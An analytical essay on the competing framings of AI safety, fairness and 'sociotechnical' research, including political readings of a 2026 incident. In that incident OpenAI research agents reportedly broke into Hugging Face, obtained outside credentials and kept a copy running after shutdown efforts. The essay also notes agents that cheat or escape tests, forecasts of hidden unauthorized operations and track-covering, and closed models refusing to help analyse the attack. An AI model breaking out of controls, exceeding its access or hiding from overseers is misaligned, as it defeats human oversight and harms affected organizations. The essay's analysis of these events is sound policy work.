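The fields have different histories. Robotics had to deal with people from the start, because technicians operated the earliest robots remotely. Fairness research grew out of data mining, gained attention through ProPublica's investigation of risk scores, and by 2021 had a conference that welcomed lawyers and social scientists. AI safety had no independent conference then, but had attracted philanthropic organizations and leaders of the AI industry.

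Andrus and colleagues argue that each field claims authority over a public problem by describing it in terms its own methods can handle. For example, an engineer can calculate how an automated car should change lanes safely among unpredictable drivers, but in doing so assumes that such cars are the right way for people to travel. They add that the fields' inconsistent standards make it hard to say who counts as an AI expert or who is responsible when a system fails. They propose training graduate students in something like a medical or legal clinic, where students would work with real clients under supervision.

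This is an interpretation of the fields' histories, and it doesn't measure anyone's influence. It is also out of date, since safety researchers now spend much of their time on agents that cheat or break out of tests, which is closer to the study of accidents. The proposed clinics would bring work to universities, which employed four of the five researchers. That is no reason to reject the idea, but critics of developers' self-interest should consider academics' self-interest too.

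### What peer-reviewed safety research covers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tested the common belief that AI safety is mainly about human extinction. On 1 November 2023 they searched two indexes of academic papers for AI terms combined with variations of "safe", "robust" and "align". They found 2,666 papers and added another 117 by tracing related work from 11 influential papers. They screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 383.

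They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. Noisy data and unusual inputs were the most common, followed by inadequate monitoring and badly specified systems. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included theoretical work on agents that resist correction and on malevolent superintelligence. The most common kind of contribution was a new algorithm tested in practice. A separate analysis of the words in titles and abstracts produced four clusters. The largest concerned people and society, including trust and accountability, and the others concerned reinforcement learning, classification and deliberate attacks.

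Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older work on making technology reliable, and that defining it by extinction risk may put off researchers with other motives. This result depends partly on their search, which left out most preprints and all discussion in online forums, where much of the argument about extinction takes place. They also excluded papers tied to a single application, so a field study of how one hospital used an alarm would probably not have qualified. The review is good evidence that the field is broader than its reputation, but poor evidence of how much sociotechnical research exists. They also suggest that a broader definition could bring in more funding, but they don't test this prediction.

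### "Sociotechnical" as a policy term

Researchers at London's Tavistock Institute coined "socio-technical" after the Second World War. A mine owner had bought large coal-cutting machines that should have raised output, but the miners slowed down. They had worked in small, stable teams paid by the weight of coal they dug, and the machines broke up those teams. The researchers concluded that the owner had to consider the machinery and the miners' social structure together.

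By 2024 the word "sociotechnical" appeared in the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a British government document introducing its AI Safety Institute, and the research pages of leading AI companies. Chen and Metcalf complain that some official documents never define it and that others use it only to say that technology and society interact. They use it to assign responsibility more widely, holding developers accountable for what their products do after release, along with the organizations that deploy the products and the regulators that oversee them.

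The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made the political case for a sociotechnical approach in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarizes it as an argument against a narrow technical approach and for studying AI's risks within the broader systems AI is part of. They wrote that "only" a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI, but a one-page editorial leaves little room to support such a strong claim.

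Broadening the definition of AI safety also drew opposition. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who objected to using one term for both human extinction and the diversity of people in generated images. He said the confusion benefits diversity campaigners who are good at navigating bureaucracies. He is inferring a motive, and one could as easily say that investors benefit from a narrow definition.

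### Competing narratives

People who prefer technical explanations can hold different views of technology. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, describe two extreme narratives. "Sociotechnical dogmatism" holds that better technology will solve society's problems and that slowing it down is a mistake. "Sociotechnical skepticism" emphasizes AI's unacceptable risks. They find that investors and politicians who oppose regulation often promote the first, while journalists, advocacy groups and academics mainly promote the second.

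People who worry about extremely powerful AI fit neither narrative. They expect the technology to become as capable as its enthusiasts say, but many want to slow it down. They often think the danger comes from the model's goals, so here a technical explanation leads people to call for restraint.

Watson and colleagues defend what they call sociotechnical pragmatism, which combines changes to technology with institutional reform and adjusts both as evidence comes in. The proposal is sensible, but a middle position is easy to defend when, as they acknowledge, few people hold the strong version of either narrative. It is harder to say which reform should come first when money is short.

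### Political readings of the 2026 incidents

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote in August that, in her personal view, the break-in felt more than halfway to an AI takeover compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier. She thinks agents will probably soon be able to keep a hidden, unauthorized operation running inside an AI company, and that later agents may cover their tracks too well to give another clear warning. She accepts that the agents in July were not trying very hard to hide from people. Her forecast also depends on several further steps, such as companies handing most of their work to compromised systems.

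Others who see the incident as a warning about control support different policies. CSET's *Helen Toner* (2026) summarizes Toner's argument that oversight should cover the advanced systems companies use internally, as well as testing before release. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, notes that no federal rule requires developers to report on internal models or incidents, and recommends more secure sharing of information with the government. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks attempts at control are futile and wants policy to focus on defence, according to Berkman Klein Center's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026).

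More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* lists the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Their support for the letter counts against the idea that blaming the model simply serves developers, though slower development could also benefit companies that are already ahead.

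Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, attribute an incident at OpenAI to conventional safeguard failures. They describe a 64-day sequence, from the first warning signs on 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI found a last copy of a research model still running. They want investigators, including a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, to start with managers' decisions. They warn that starting with the model's behaviour could give the company its defence.

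They also say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI added partial protections on 5 and 6 July before restarting the tests, and the agents still broke into Hugging Face within days. This doesn't refute their claim, because it shows only that weak controls failed. But it does suggest that control takes more than noticing a problem and patching it.

Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a conservative opinion article, also blames people at OpenAI, but uses this to criticize calls for more government authority. Attorneys general can enforce existing laws without new powers, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Townhall oversimplifies the incident by describing the agents as one model that ran 1,200 times, which leaves out their cooperation, a large part of what alarmed Cotra.

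A capable agent and weak security can both help explain an incident, and one expert's comments fit both explanations. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told reporters that the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations, according to KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. When OpenAI later disclosed that its models had also reached credentials for four outside accounts, he said of some of these cases that "the front door was left open", as The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports.

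Companies also drew commercial lessons. Leading closed models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it used a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which sells the chips that run such models, cited this when it launched an alliance to promote open AI tools for defenders. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells closed models, replied that open access might sometimes help attackers more than defenders, and that testing before release should settle the question. Commercial interest would predict both of these positions, but not OpenAI's. It also sells closed models, yet it signed an open letter with alliance members against premature restrictions on open ones.

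### Depoliticized harm and diffuse responsibility

Critics say that technical framing depoliticizes harm by turning a dispute about who should bear it into an engineering task. Chen and Metcalf give the example of OpenAI's efforts to remove toxic language from a chatbot. To get labelled examples, the company hired a firm in Kenya whose poorly paid workers had to read descriptions of sexual abuse and racist hate speech. A test of the chatbot would have measured the improvement for users but not the harm to those workers.

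Technical corrections can also serve political ends. Watson and colleagues cite a health screening algorithm, used on millions of Americans, that was biased against Black patients. Simulations suggested that correcting it would nearly triple the number of Black patients who received attention for chronic illnesses. Technical language can still leave management's role visible. OpenAI called its models' actions "misaligned", but Nguyen and colleagues built their timeline of management failures largely from OpenAI's own disclosures.

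The opposite criticism is that sociotechnical framing can make so many people responsible that nobody has to act. If the developer, the customer and the regulator are all accountable, each can wait for the others. Chen and Metcalf concede that some technologists have arguably used the word "sociotechnical" to dismiss social problems as outside their job. The NTSB's non-binding recommendations have the same weakness when they go to several organizations, whereas a recall binds one manufacturer.

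A court can hold several defendants liable for the same injury, so shared responsibility need not be weak. It is also clearer when investigators identify particular decisions, as Nguyen and colleagues do with OpenAI's choice to restart its tests on 7 July. Both criticisms describe real risks, but nobody has measured how often either framing has these effects. Either kind of explanation is less likely to have them if it states who must change what and who pays for the change.

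### Combining the approaches

Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 workshop at Stanford University that brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. One of the workshop's hosts, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, noted that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups. Academics from both fields can therefore work together and still exclude the people a system affects.

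*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict over priorities and solutions, but finds that the groups all want AI deployment to be beneficial. Starting from this shared aim makes cooperation easier, but it sets aside the view that some systems should not be deployed at all. When Kapoor and Narayanan combined the approaches, they gave up their earlier confidence that companies would take basic precautions.

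Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch uses machine learning to help staff identify sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its designers had planned around doctors' expertise, but researchers who studied the programme found that nurses and technicians did most of the interpreting of its output. They had to adapt their routines and find new ways of communicating with doctors before the tool could work well. Another hospital could install the same software much faster than its staff could make similar changes.
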